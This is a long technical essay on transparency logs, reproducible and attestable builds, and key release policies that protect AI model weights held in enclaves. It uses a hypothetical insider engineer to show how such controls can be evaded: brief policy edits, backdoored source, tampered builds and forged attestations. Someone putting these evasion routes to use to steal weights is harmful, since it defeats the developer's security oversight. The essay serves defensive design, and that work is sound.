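entry              8
type               policy edit
key                weights key, version 1
old policy digest  5e0c...91
new policy digest  b7d2...4a
new policy text    (complete, four measurements)
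change             adds the measurement released in entry 7
submitted by       inference engineer (signature)
approved by        policy administrator (signature)
reason             "Faster batching on the new servers"
submitted          17 November 2026, 18:02 UTC
takes effect       17 November 2026, 18:05 UTC
```

The digests form a chain, so the new digest in entry 6, the previous policy edit, should be `5e0c...91`. If it isn't, somebody changed the policy between the two entries without logging it. A reader can also hash the policy text to check that the result is `b7d2...4a`, then compare the text with entry 6's to confirm that one added line is the only difference. The full text is about a kilobyte, so there is no reason to log only its digest.

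Readers have to judge a policy by its text because descriptions of it can be wrong. Microsoft's examples page describes one policy as checking an enclave's signer or its measurement, but the policy uses `allOf`, which requires both. The policy is therefore stricter than described. The opposite mistake would leave a policy looser than described, and a reader who relied on the "reason" field would miss it.

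A careful reader would question a few things in entry 8. This developer's routine releases replace the oldest version, which keeps the list at three, but this one brings it to four. The edit takes effect three minutes after submission, which is fast for a performance improvement. The approver's signature shows whose key signed the change, so the reader knows whom to contact, but it can't prove that the administrator understood the change or personally signed it.

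An hour later, entry 9 removes the measurement, and the new digest is `5e0c...91` again. The two entries show that a program was eligible for the real weights for one hour, which the current policy doesn't show. The engineer says it was a failed experiment, but experiments belong on the test system, with a worthless key.

These entries don't show whether the program started in that hour. To find out, the reader needs a record of key releases, like the one AWS makes when an enclave uses a key. Before each release, the key service could add an entry with the time, the measurement and the digest of the policy it applied. A developer that starts a few hundred enclaves a day would add around a hundred thousand entries a year. Automated checks can handle that many entries and would quickly find a release under policy `b7d2...4a`.

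#### Checking that a policy is the latest

To enforce this log, the key service must check more than an inclusion proof. If the administrator restores the policy from entry 8 a month after entry 9 removed it, the inclusion proof for entry 8 will still be valid, because entries are never deleted from the log. A key service that checks only that proof will accept the engineer's program again without any new entry.

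The service therefore has to establish that no later edit exists. The log gains about a hundred software releases and policy edits a year, so the service can read them all, up to a checkpoint with recent witness signatures, and apply the policy from the last edit. If the developer also logs key releases, it should keep the policy edits in a separate log so that the service can still read them quickly. The administrator might try to supply an old checkpoint from before entry 9, but the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures would reveal its age, provided the service has a clock that the host can't set back.

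A log outage could prevent the developer from removing a release with a dangerous flaw. The key service can safely accept a removal at once and log it afterwards, because a shorter list can't expose the weights. It should never accept an addition before logging it.

### Who may change the code that enforces the log

If policy changes are logged, an attacker has reason to target the code that logs them. If that code's releases are logged too, the next target is whatever checks those releases, and so on. Each design ends this chain at some point.

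| Design | What an insider can still change | Who has to be trusted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Azure key with an immutable policy | Which key and policy protect the next copy of the weights | Microsoft, which runs the key and attestation services |
| AWS key with an audit log | The policy, leaving a record | AWS, and whoever controls the trail |
| Microsoft's key service with a ledger | The policy, leaving a ledger entry | Reviewers of the key service's code, Microsoft's attestation service, chip makers |
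| dstack | The contract's list, leaving a public transaction | Whoever can approve new versions of the key service, and the blockchain |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Which manifest the key service pins | Whoever runs the key service |
| CORDE | The values supplied when the service starts | Reviewers of the code, and chip makers |

dstack's regress is easy to follow because most of it is public. A second smart contract lists the measurements of dstack's own key service. A new copy of the key service gets the master key from an existing copy only if its measurement is on that list. Whoever owns this contract can approve a malicious version and, through it, obtain the keys of every application, but has to do so in a public transaction. The owner of an application's contract can't prevent it.

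Microsoft's approach is to log the tools as well as the software they produce. Russinovich's 2026 slides show a build system that runs in an enclave and sends its output to a signing service. The service signs only code that matches a policy, and the code is then logged in the Signing Transparency ledger. That ledger already covers Microsoft's attestation service, which Azure's key release relies on to verify what an enclave is running.

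Shiina and colleagues state that CORDE assumes the chip makers do their part in attestation correctly. They also state that it leaves users to establish whether the two measurements identify good code, by reading the source or relying on an auditor.

Each layer that checks another must itself be checked, but this gets easier further up because each layer changes less often than the one below it. Outsiders could not review every weekly release, but a few of them could spend a month reviewing the key service's first version and be present when it receives the key. However, a patient insider will also target the key service, because one backdoor there is enough.

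The regress should also end with someone outside the developer. Nobody on the developer's staff can change AMD's processor firmware or, acting alone, approve a policy that needs another company's signature. However, insiders at the outside company then become a risk. For example, if a developer keeps its key in Azure under an immutable policy, the key is protected from the developer's own administrators but exposed to anyone who can change the software of Microsoft's key service.

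## What a log entry reveals about the software, and what it does not

Once the key service refuses every unlogged program, the engineer has to enter the fourth program in the log, where colleagues can see it. The third premise is that those colleagues can then tell it apart from an ordinary release.

In the simplest kind of log, readers can't tell what changed in the software. Entry 7 would hold a measurement (a hash of the software), a date and a signature. The measurement would differ from the one in entry 5, but almost every release changes it. Rewording an error message and adding a routine that leaks the key both produce a completely different hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats a point that Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004: a hash identifies a program without describing it. Someone who has only the hash can confirm that the matching program is running, but for everything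 else has to trust whoever supplied the hash, in this case the engineer.

### Evidence behind the hash

The developer can attach several kinds of evidence to an entry, the most basic being the compiled program. A reader can calculate the program's measurement, check it against the entry, and reverse-engineer the program to find out what it does. In *Transparency has value*, the blogger deeglaze considers this possible but slow and error-prone.

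Source code is much easier to read, but the reader needs a way to connect it to the measurement. Otherwise the engineer can pair the harmless source of the current release with the measurement of the malicious program. A reader can build the program from the source and compare measurements, or rely on provenance, a signed record of which system built the program, from which source and with which settings. If the build runs inside an enclave, the hardware signs that record. A reviewer can also examine the source and sign an endorsement of it.

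With all of this attached, the engineer's entry might look like this, with shortened digests:

```
entry              7
type               release
program            inference server
measurement        c41f...08
source             snapshot 9a3e...d7, copy held by the review team
build recipe       77b0...1c
built by           release build system (signature)
rebuilt by         review team, same measurement (signature)
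endorsed by        inference engineer, until 8 December 2026 (signature)
```

The source and the recipe appear in the entry only as hashes, so someone must store the files themselves where the engineer can't delete them. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that the log service reject any entry that lacks supporting evidence. It could require a reproducible build or one performed in an enclave, a report from a code-scanning tool, and a copy of the build materials in storage that the software's provider doesn't control. The researchers would keep the log service small and leave heavy work such as compiling to separate enclaves, which report their results to it. Under such rules, a release without source would get no entry and therefore no key.

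### Who has reviewed the code

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* sorts this evidence into three levels by who has reviewed the code. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below it.

At level 1, the company's own reviewers approve the source and sign an endorsement that names the binary by its hash and states how long the approval lasts. They publish the endorsement in a log that an independent party runs. Outsiders can't see the code, but they can conclude that the company stands behind this binary and can't disown it later. They can also spot odd patterns, such as two releases with the same version number.

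Level 2 adds outside reviewers who have access to the source. The company gives them a provenance statement listing the tools, commands and options used in the build. Each reviewer builds the program independently, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and publishes a signed certificate. A reader can then conclude that someone outside the company examined the code that is running. The reader still needs to read the certificate, because it may describe serious flaws.

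These reviews take time, and a company may not want to delay an urgent security patch for them. The framework therefore lets the company release first and promise, in its signed endorsement, that a certificate will follow by a stated date. This is a reasonable compromise for a service that handles users' prompts, since a bad release exposes data only until it is withdrawn. If the key protects weights, though, the engineer could label the fourth program an urgent patch and obtain the key before the review is due.

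At level 3 the source is public, so anyone can carry out the same checks, but publication does not ensure that anyone reviews the code thoroughly. The framework's examples are Heartbleed, Log4Shell and Shellshock, which were serious flaws in widely used open-source programs.

The hypothetical developer's staff can already read its source code, so another team could rebuild and examine every release without the company publishing anything. This review would still be level 1 under the framework, because the reviewers work for the company. But it would provide most of level 2's protection against the engineer, as long as the reviewers don't report to the engineer's manager or rely on the engineer's explanation of the change. It would not protect against a thief who controls both teams.

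### How often rebuilding works

Checking source against a measurement is easiest with a reproducible build, which gives anyone a bit-for-bit identical binary from the same source. Ordinary builds don't do this because compilers insert the build time or the source folder's name, file systems list files in different orders, and some tools add random identifiers. A one-bit difference makes the match fail just as a different program would. A reviewer also needs the complete set of build tools, an environment without such variation, and roughly as much computing power as the original build used, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026).

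Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how many enclave programs an outsider can actually rebuild. They collected 115 deployments: 95 from a public list of open-source projects for SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates single processes, and 21 from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces, with one project on both lists. For each they looked for source code with build instructions, and for a reference measurement or a released binary from which to calculate one. Only 27 deployments had both. The other 88, or 77%, failed before anyone could attempt a comparison. (The abstract says 80%, which doesn't fit the counts in the body of the paper.)

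The researchers then followed the public instructions for the 27, and seven gave the reference measurement. Of the other 20, two would not compile because components had disappeared. The researchers wrote to the developers of all 20 and, with their answers, reproduced three more. In total, they reproduced ten out of 115, or just under 9%.

The causes were mostly mundane. One of the three was the Intel version of CCF, the Microsoft software that also runs the company's Signing Transparency log. It matched only after Microsoft's developers disclosed which folder their build system compiles the code in. The newer AMD version matched from the public documentation alone. Two other projects create a new certificate during every build, so no two builds match. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, publishes the source of its Intel enclave, but the build includes a signature made with a key that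 the project keeps private, so users can read the code but can't verify that the enclave is running it.

These figures reflect the habits of enclave developers more than the difficulty of the task. More than four fifths of the deployments use SGX and about a quarter are academic work, whereas large models need enclaves the size of a virtual machine. Only four of the 15 deployments on AMD's virtual-machine enclaves came with both source and a reference, but all four matched. The build tools also made a difference. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools such as Nix or Bazel, which can fix every input by its hash, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. Seven projects is a very small group, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

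Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Only one called reproducibility a priority. Seven first took the word in its academic sense, that other people can repeat published results. One participant said a colleague worked full time for five or six weeks to make an existing build reproducible. The participant who treated reproducibility as a priority estimated that it had taken 5% to 10% of development effort over the years, and said customers often lose interest once they learn what verification involves.

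A company that guards its own weights is both the supplier and the customer, and six weeks of one engineer's time costs little compared with training a model. One participant noted that publishing source code promptly after a security fix shows attackers the flaw before everybody has installed the fix. Rebuilding the software internally avoids this problem.

#### Whether a reproducible build stays reproducible

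deeglaze accepts that a reproducible build is excellent if a project can maintain one, but doubts that most projects can. Updates to compilers and libraries tend to bring the variation back, and the maintainers of those libraries may not care. Debian's experience supports this. The project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and the share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell only from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 one.

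The invented developer's staff may come to treat occasional failures as normal. Suppose the review team's rebuild fails to match in five of the year's fifty releases, each time because of a harmless change in a tool. People will learn to approve the release and fix the build later, and the engineer can wait for a week when this happens. If the key service requires a match, the engineer can't do this, but an urgent patch may have to wait while somebody looks for a stray timestamp.

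### Provenance and its limits

deeglaze would rather have a trustworthy build service vouch for the link between source and binary, whether or not anyone can repeat the build. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a standard for such records and for the build systems that issue them. Two of its levels matter here. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces signed provenance. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing credentials out of their reach.

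An attack in May 2026 showed the difference. According to SLSA (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and the attack then spread to more than 170 packages. The attackers submitted a proposed change to the project, and an automated workflow ran their code with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release build later reused. During that build, the files read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages.

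Every malicious package carried valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so checking those fields would have revealed nothing wrong. The provenance met SLSA Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 service would have stopped the attackers from poisoning the cache, and that an independent rebuild would have produced a different result from the poisoned build.

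The engineer has an advantage over those attackers because the invented developer's build system is supposed to run the engineer's code. If the build system only meets Level 2, the engineer may be able to tamper with a build and still obtain correct-looking provenance for entry 7. Level 3 moves the trust from everyone who can start a build to the few people who run the build service. At either level, provenance records where the source came from but doesn't show whether it is malicious.

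### Building inside an enclave

The developer can reduce its reliance on the people who run the build service by putting the build in an enclave. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. An enclave starts from a public image that contains the build tools.
2. A supervising program inside the enclave opens a sandbox, a compartment that limits what the code in it can do. The sandbox downloads the source and reports its hash. The supervisor accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs.
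3. The build runs in the sandbox, which reports the hash of the finished program.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the measurement of the image, the hash of the source and the hash of the program.
5. The system publishes the attestation in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because the enclave's measurement covers only the enclave's state at startup. A build runs whatever scripts the project contains, so without the sandbox a malicious script could later replace the source hash with a different one.

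In tests, starting the enclave took about 42 seconds, and builds took 14% longer than on an ordinary server, or more than 60% longer with a stricter sandbox. The system built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, all without changes to their source. These delays are negligible for a developer who releases once a week.

Hugenroth and colleagues believe their design would have prevented or substantially hindered the attack on SolarWinds, whose network software many companies and government agencies used. In 2020, intruders on the company's build server added code to its updates. Nobody had changed the source code in the repository, so investigators found the added code only by examining the build machines.

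According to *Kettle* (2026), which presents a later system of this type, reproducible builds minimise trust by having people repeat the build, while attestable builds save that work but require trust in the hardware. Kettle's own releases are reproducible, so anyone can check the builder before relying on its attestations. A mathematical proof that a given compiler turned given source into a given binary would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Imamura judges current proof systems too slow for a full software build.

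An attestable build adds a risk even for the hypothetical developer, who already trusts enclave hardware to protect the weights while the model runs. The build enclave may run on a different machine, and anyone with access to that machine may be able to forge its attestation. A second team that rebuilds the program on its own computers would notice the forgery. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that the result is trustworthy if any one of the enclaves is. A developer could rely on the reproducible build in normal weeks and accept the attestable one, with a prompt investigation, when the rebuild doesn't match and a patch can't wait.

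### Audits of code that readers may not see

An AI developer may want to keep its inference code private, since the code can reveal how the model works. Imamura proposes running the review itself in an enclave. An auditing program, whose own code is public, reads the private source, applies tools such as a vulnerability scanner or an AI reviewer, and produces an attestation that links the results to the hash of the source. An attestable build of the same source links that hash to the measurement of the resulting program. A reader can then conclude that the running program passed certain checks, without seeing the source. Imamura has built a small demonstration that runs a security scanner on Python scripts.

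An automatic audit can find only the problems it checks for, and a standard scanner may have no rule against writing a particular 32 bytes into an error message. The developer also chooses which results to present. It could run twenty audits and publish the one that found nothing, so Imamura advises the relying party to specify in advance which audit it requires. An automatic audit is at best an extra check for internal reviewers, who can read the code.

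### Which attacks the log exposes

The table assumes that entries carry the source, that a second team rebuilds every release, and that the key service checks the log correctly.

| What happens | Does the log expose it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody runs an unlogged release | Yes, because the entry is missing | The key service's refusal |
| Somebody logs a release without source | Yes, the gap is visible | A rule that rejects incomplete entries |
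| Reviewers overlook a backdoor in the source | No, but the evidence stays available | A closer reading later |
| Somebody tampers with the build of honest source | Yes, the rebuild doesn't match | Build Level 3 or an attestable build would prevent much of it |
| Somebody changes settings that the measurement doesn't cover | No | Measuring the settings as well |
| Genuine code has a flaw | No, but the log shows which releases contain it | Testing, or an outside report |
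| Somebody runs an old, vulnerable release | No, its entry is genuine | Expiry dates, or a record of every key release |
| Somebody forges an attestation with a broken chip's key | No, the entry is genuine | A list of accepted processors |

A missing entry can be detected only by comparing the log with the key service's record of the keys it has released. A simple program can do this every few minutes and report any measurement without an entry.

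A backdoor in the source is the hardest case for reviewers, even though they have everything they need to find it. They can compare the source for entry 7 with the source for entry 5 and read only the differences. Suppose the engineer changed 400 lines to speed up batching. The theft may depend on a single line that adds "diagnostic state", including the memory that holds the key, to an error message. A careful reviewer could catch this, but one with eleven other changes to read that week could easily miss it.

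Reviewers can also read the right source repository and miss a malicious file used in the build. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package found on many Linux systems, an attacker put a malicious file in the archive that went to the people who build the software, but not in the public repository. A rebuild helps only if it starts from exactly the files that the log entry identifies.

A log entry can also miss settings and code, because a virtual-machine enclave may load libraries, configuration files or whole programs after the hardware has measured it. Imamura points out that a library on the machine can change without any change to the application that uses it. Reviewers could then study the source of entry 7 line by line while the enclave runs something else. WhatsApp's enclaves had this weakness in their configuration settings. Developers can have the enclave's operating system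 record the hash of each file it opens in a register that nobody can reset to an earlier value, and the hardware can include that register in the attestation. This solves the problem only if the key service checks the extra values and the log lists what they should be.

The measurement may cover code that the developer did not write. deeglaze notes that cloud providers supply the firmware that starts their customers' confidential virtual machines, and may replace it without notice, for instance to fix a flaw. The measurement then changes even though the developer has released nothing. The developer's key service will refuse the new machines until an administrator approves a measurement that nobody on the review team can explain, and an insider could exploit this. Amazon publishes reproducible firmware, which would let the review team rebuild this part too. deeglaze argues that all providers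 should announce firmware releases, with their source, well before using them.

The log is most useful after the fact for dealing with accidental flaws. If somebody finds a bug in a library, the developer can look up every release that includes it and remove those measurements. Outside researchers can publish signed warnings about particular binaries in the same log, and relying parties can refuse any binary with an open warning.

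The old release in the policy remains a problem because its log entry was accurate when it was written. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe receipts proving that an entry, even one months old, was still the latest in its series when the log service issued the receipt, perhaps a day ago. The key service could demand such a receipt, but the hypothetical developer keeps its previous release as a fallback, so the service can't accept only the latest. The developer can instead make each endorsement expire soon and let the old release lapse unless a reviewer renews it.

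Forged attestations leave no trace in the log. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack published in 2026 in which researchers placed a device on a server's memory connection and extracted the keys that current enclave hardware uses to sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer appear to be an enclave running the current, fully reviewed release. Hugenroth and colleagues note that a developer can stop trusting everything a compromised chip has attested and rebuild it elsewhere. This repairs the affected builds, but it doesn't recover stolen weights.

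The engineer on the inference team probably has no physical access to the servers, but a technician at the data centre may. The technician could attack the hardware without approving a program or editing a policy, so the log of releases is of almost no use against them. Even a list of accepted processors doesn't help if the compromised chip is one of the developer's own.

### What the engineer can still hide

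If software must be logged and rebuilt from source before the key service releases the key, an engineer can't run a secret program, submit one without source, or pair harmless source with a different binary, unless somebody on the review team helps. Edits to the key release policy also become visible before the key is released. If the rebuild happens only after the release, colleagues discover all of these acts, except running an unlogged program, only once the weights are gone.

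The engineer's best remaining option is to put code for the theft in the source and hope that nobody notices. The log then gives investigators a record of the exact source, the engineer's signature and the names of the reviewers who approved it.

A record of who wrote a line of code may not show why they wrote it. Programmers often leak secrets into error messages by accident, so an engineer who did it deliberately could claim it was a mistake. The log is a weaker deterrent to someone who expects to be identified but believed. Investigators would need other evidence, such as who collected the error messages from the server or who copied the encrypted weights in the preceding weeks.

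## Public logs, internal logs and logs with hidden contents

A log entry is useful only to people who can read it. Apple and Meta publish their logs because their services handle other people's messages, and those people may want proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to inference: the model's owner, the data's owner, and the company that provides the computers. When a developer runs its own model and wants to protect the weights, it is both the model's owner and the provider. No outside user is asking for proof, so the developer can decide who reads the log.

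### Why a developer might publish its log

Everyone who reads an internal log works for the same company as the person they are watching. A manager can move a reviewer to other work, an administrator can withdraw access, and a colleague may accept an excuse such as a failed experiment because a formal complaint would be awkward. A dishonest engineer could influence some of these readers, and a senior thief might influence all of them. Nobody at the developer can influence every reader of a public log, because nobody there knows who they all are.

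Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* guide says that public logs have revealed problems at many certificate authorities, often problems that the authorities didn't know about. In 2015 Google caught Symantec, then a large authority, issuing unauthorised test certificates for google.com and 75 other domains, according to Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*.

A company may also know about a problem and say nothing, as DigiNotar did for more than a month after its breach. If the invented developer lost its weights, a public log would show everyone that a fourth measurement had been eligible for the key for an hour. Outsiders could also check some of the developer's promises. For example, if it said that two people approve every policy edit, anyone could count the signatures.

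A public log is also hard to erase, because anyone can keep a copy. Mozilla's summary of arguments, *CA/CT Redaction*, notes that traces of a website elsewhere on the internet can fade, but nobody can remove a certificate from the logs. If one company holds every copy of a log, someone with enough access can delete them all.

However, public readers would be less useful for weights than they are for certificates. Every certificate names a website, and the website's owner knows whether they requested the certificate. Only the developer's staff know whether they expected entry 7, the engineer's program, so an outsider who noticed the brief fourth measurement would have to ask the developer about it.

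### What a public log gives away

A competitor who read the hypothetical developer's log for a year would learn how often it ships and when it adopted a second type of server. A burst of releases might reveal a product launch a week early. Mozilla lists a similar concern about certificates, which can expose a new product before it is announced.

A public log would help attackers. If an urgent release appears on a Sunday night and the previous release stays on the list for another twelve days as a fallback, attackers can guess that the old release has a serious flaw. They can also see that the key service still accepts it, and when it will stop. Entries like the engineer's policy edit name the people who submit and approve changes, which gives attackers a list of employees to bribe or deceive.

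Mistakes in a public log are permanent too, so an engineer who typed a customer's name into the "reason" field could not remove it. Roberts and Levin point out in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent* that website administrators may inadvertently put information in certificates that anyone can then mine.

The people best able to judge an entry are the developer's own employees, who can read the source code and ask what a change is for. For outsiders to judge entries as well, the developer would have to publish the code, which would reveal much of how it runs its models.

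Secrecy keeps a weights log's list of vulnerable releases from attackers who have no access yet, but it does nothing against the engineer, who can read an internal log anyway. Some security specialists would call this secrecy mere obscurity, which is only partly right here. Mozilla records the same objection to hiding website names, which leak in other ways.

### How browser makers received hidden names

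A log could in principle hide the sensitive parts of each entry and publish the rest. Certificate authorities tried this with website names because some customers did not want the names of internal servers in a public log.

After the unauthorised test certificates, Google announced that Chrome would reject any Symantec certificate issued from 1 June 2016 that was not in the logs. Two months before that date, Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, asked how much of a name Chrome should let certificate authorities hide. A reader would learn nothing from an entry for `*.?.com`, where the question mark replaces the hidden part, because it could belong to almost anyone. Even `?.example.com` worried the owners of some domains, because it could stand for the company's main website, its mail server or a test machine, which different teams may run. As a compromise, Sleevi proposed allowing `?.secret.example.com`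 but nothing shorter.

Others doubted that authorities would respect any limit. Nick Lamb, a website owner, predicted that they would immediately abuse the option and defend themselves by saying the rules were too complicated. Ben Laurie suggested letting each domain's owner decide how much to hide.

In May, Chrome decided not to recognise hidden names. Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, explained that the existing standard had no such feature, and said Chrome might reconsider if somebody resolved the concerns. Symantec still set up a separate log for entries with hidden names, called Deneb, which Chrome did not trust. Readers could not verify Deneb's checkpoints until mid-June, because the page that was supposed to contain the log's public key at first gave only its hash.

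Symantec could not confine the entries to Deneb, either. Andrew Ayer, whose company sells log monitoring, found a Deneb entry in two logs that Chrome did trust. Anyone can download a signed entry from one log and submit it to another, and Peter Bowen, who ran a certificate authority, said he had done so several times. Sleevi suggested that Deneb could damage the signature before publishing an entry, so that no other log would accept it, but the signature was also the proof that Symantec had authorised the certificate.

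Chrome 53 enforced the rule that September. Visitors to a Chase Bank rewards site got a full-page warning, and United Airlines had replaced its certificates just in time. These were public websites, so their names were not secret. Ayer also found hidden names for sites at Amazon, FedEx, Goldman Sachs and Siemens that were probably public. He partly blamed Symantec's instructions, which said that browsers "may" display warnings when Chrome certainly would. If the invented developer let engineers mark entries as confidential, many would probably mark routine ones, and the engineer's entry would not stand out.

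Mozilla's summary also raises the problem of what a domain's owner can do about a hidden entry they did not request. The owner could ask the certificate authority to reveal the name. An attacker can block the request if the person who obtained the certificate is allowed to object, but without that right, somebody else might use the process to uncover names that are legitimately private.

The standards group moved the topic of hidden names into a separate draft, which expired in July 2017. That November, Stradling offered in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* to resume work if Google's concerns could be addressed first. Chromium's guide now says that Chrome doesn't support hiding names and has no plans to. DigiCert's *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs* explains that customers who object to Chrome's logging requirement can use a private authority. Browsers don't trust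 such an authority unless configured to.

Browser makers require full disclosure of certificates that the public relies on, but not of those that only a company's own devices rely on. A log for weights resembles the second case, since only the developer's key service relies on it. But Chrome could refuse Symantec's hidden entries because Google was independent of Symantec. The developer's log has no such independent check unless an outsider runs part of the key service or has to approve the log.

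### Why hashing an easily guessed value hides little

Messeri's *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* lists several successive designs for hiding names. The first replaced the hidden part with a question mark, and a later one replaced it with a hash of that part. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches.

In a 2016 message to the standards group, Manger gave the example of a company that uses eight-digit customer numbers in its server names. The hash covered the number and an identifier disclosed in the log entry, so an attacker could find the number by trying at most 100 million possibilities, which takes seconds. Stradling and Messeri (2017) concede in their draft that hashing a predictable name provides only "a thin layer of obfuscation". They kept the weakness partly on purpose, because a domain's owner could use the same guessing to check whether a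 hidden name belonged to that domain.

Many values in a weights log can be guessed and checked against their hashes. If 200 employees can approve a policy edit, an attacker can identify the approver from a hash of the name in at most 200 guesses, and can find out whether debugging is off in at most two. The measurement of a private program is harder to guess because outsiders don't have the code. But if the developer logs a separate hash for each component, an outsider can hash every public release of an open-source library and find out which version the enclave runs and which known flaws it has.

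The remedy is to add a salt, a random value that nobody could guess, before hashing. The developer could publish one salted hash for the whole entry:

```
In the public log
  entry 8      3f91...c6

Held by the developer and an outside reader
  salt         9d40...2b   (32 random bytes)
  entry        the full text of the policy edit

Check: hash(salt || entry) = 3f91...c6
```

No one can guess the entry from its hash without the salt, and the developer can't substitute a different text later because the hash would not match. However, if the engineer's accomplice destroys the salt or the text, nobody can find out what the hash in the public log stood for. The key service should therefore act on an entry only after an outsider has signed a receipt for the salt and the full text.

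Logging only a salted hash still reveals when the developer added the entry. To hide that, the developer could add one entry every hour, using a dummy when nothing had changed. That makes 8,760 entries a year, which a log can easily handle. An urgent patch would wait an hour at most. The outside reader would have to open the dummies too, because the developer could otherwise disguise a real change as a dummy.

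### Showing the contents to a few outsiders

The developer can also publish nothing and have outside witnesses sign the checkpoints of an internal log. An administrator then couldn't rewrite the log unnoticed, but the witnesses would see only its size and root hash. If somebody deleted the contents, the witnesses' signatures would prove only that the log once had eight entries.

According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's white paper labels the programs, revocation lists and processor identities in WhatsApp's log "auditable", and the models and system prompts "private".

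Meta gave two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, confidential access to the system's source code. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work on the message summaries. Meta had fixed 16 of the findings by the end of the review. Both firms found that the check accepted log proofs of any age, which shows that reviewers bound by confidentiality can find serious problems.

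Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that they had seen enough for "high confidence", but asked for clarity about which materials are public, which outsiders can see under an agreement, and which no outsider can see. They also noted that Cloudflare, which keeps the log, has contractual duties to Meta and not to WhatsApp's users, who have to rely on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation. This matters less for model weights, because the developer is the party that needs protection, unless the thief is the executive who manages the contract.

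A review like this covers only the code as it stood when the consultants began, and they warned that the launched version might differ. According to PPC Land, Meta updates its base enclave image every week. To keep up, an outside reader would have to read each log entry as it arrives, as the developer's own reviewers do.

The developer could also disclose entries late, as Apple does by publishing its software within 90 days. A sensible date would be after a release has been removed from the policy, when an attacker can no longer start it. If the log already contains a salted hash of the entry, outsiders can check that the text published later matches it. The original entry should include the publication date, or a developer with something to hide could keep postponing it.

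A government institute could be the standing reader. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a non-public US framework for reviewing new models, under which developers' submissions are reportedly held in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed logs of access and limits on the company's own employees. Those logs record who uses a model rather than which programs can obtain its key, but a body trusted with them could also read a log of key release policies. The institute would not depend on the developer for income, but it would hold a second copy of the list of vulnerable releases, which other governments would like to have.

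Independent research groups could also read a log. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The groups work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The same arrangement could let outsiders read a log without taking any entries away.

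For the hypothetical developer, the best arrangement is probably an internal log with outside witnesses and one permanent outside reader who receives every entry in full. Competitors would learn almost nothing, and the engineer would have to fool someone who doesn't work with their colleagues. Making the log fully public would mainly add protection against a developer that conceals a theft, but attackers could also use it to see which releases are worth attacking.

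### What an auditor's report covers

A developer might instead ask an accounting firm to certify that its log works. Apple has done something close to this for Private Cloud Compute. On 25 June 2026, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) gave its opinion that Apple's controls had been effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The opinion appears in a SOC 3 report, a standard type of report on a company's internal controls.

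EY examined how Apple brings a new server into service. Members of three Apple teams must take part. A toolkit collects each server's measurements and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log. A server must pass five checks before it gets the certificate that identifies it as genuine. The toolkit also confirms that the offline devices holding the signing keys have issued no certificates outside these sessions.

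Outsiders could not learn any of this from the log, so the report adds information. But the controls it describes concern machines entering service, and a program that steals data would pass them if its measurement were on the approved list. EY gives no opinion on Apple's AI services or wider cybersecurity programme, and it did not examine the three companies that guard some of the data centres. The report also does not cover Apple's servers at Google, because Apple announced them after the reporting period ended.

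EY notes that any such controls have limits, including against persistent attackers with advanced technical means and sophisticated social engineering. RAND's top two security levels are meant to stop these attackers. EY's report is intended only for Apple, members of its security research programme and its business customers. Anyone else may read it on condition that they do not rely on it.

An annual audit report also comes too late to stop a theft that takes an hour. EY issued its opinion almost 14 months after the period began. Such a report could still help deter theft if it covered the right things. The hypothetical developer could ask an auditor to compare every key release in the year with the log, check that each policy edit had two approvals and a matching rebuild, and ask for an explanation of any measurement that stayed on the list for less than a day, a check that would flag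 the engineer's entries.

### What AI developers have published about their own logs

Apple and Meta present their public logs as protection for users' data, not as a way to keep their own staff from copying model weights.

No AI developer appears to have published a description of a transparency log, public or internal, meant to protect its weights from insiders. Anthropic and Pattern Labs have published the most detailed design for weights in enclaves, but there is no known public account of Anthropic keeping a log of its own releases or policy edits.

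OpenAI has said more about customers' data. In August 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details of Private Safety Processing were not public, and OpenAI promised a white paper for September. Faisal describes its Private Inference service as running in attested environments whose security others can verify. None of these announcements covers who can approve the code that reads OpenAI's weights.

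Google is less open about Private AI Compute than Apple and Meta are about their services. *OpenPcc* notes that Google's service is closed-source and that outsiders have no binary to inspect. Google has released a summary of an audit by NCC Group, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

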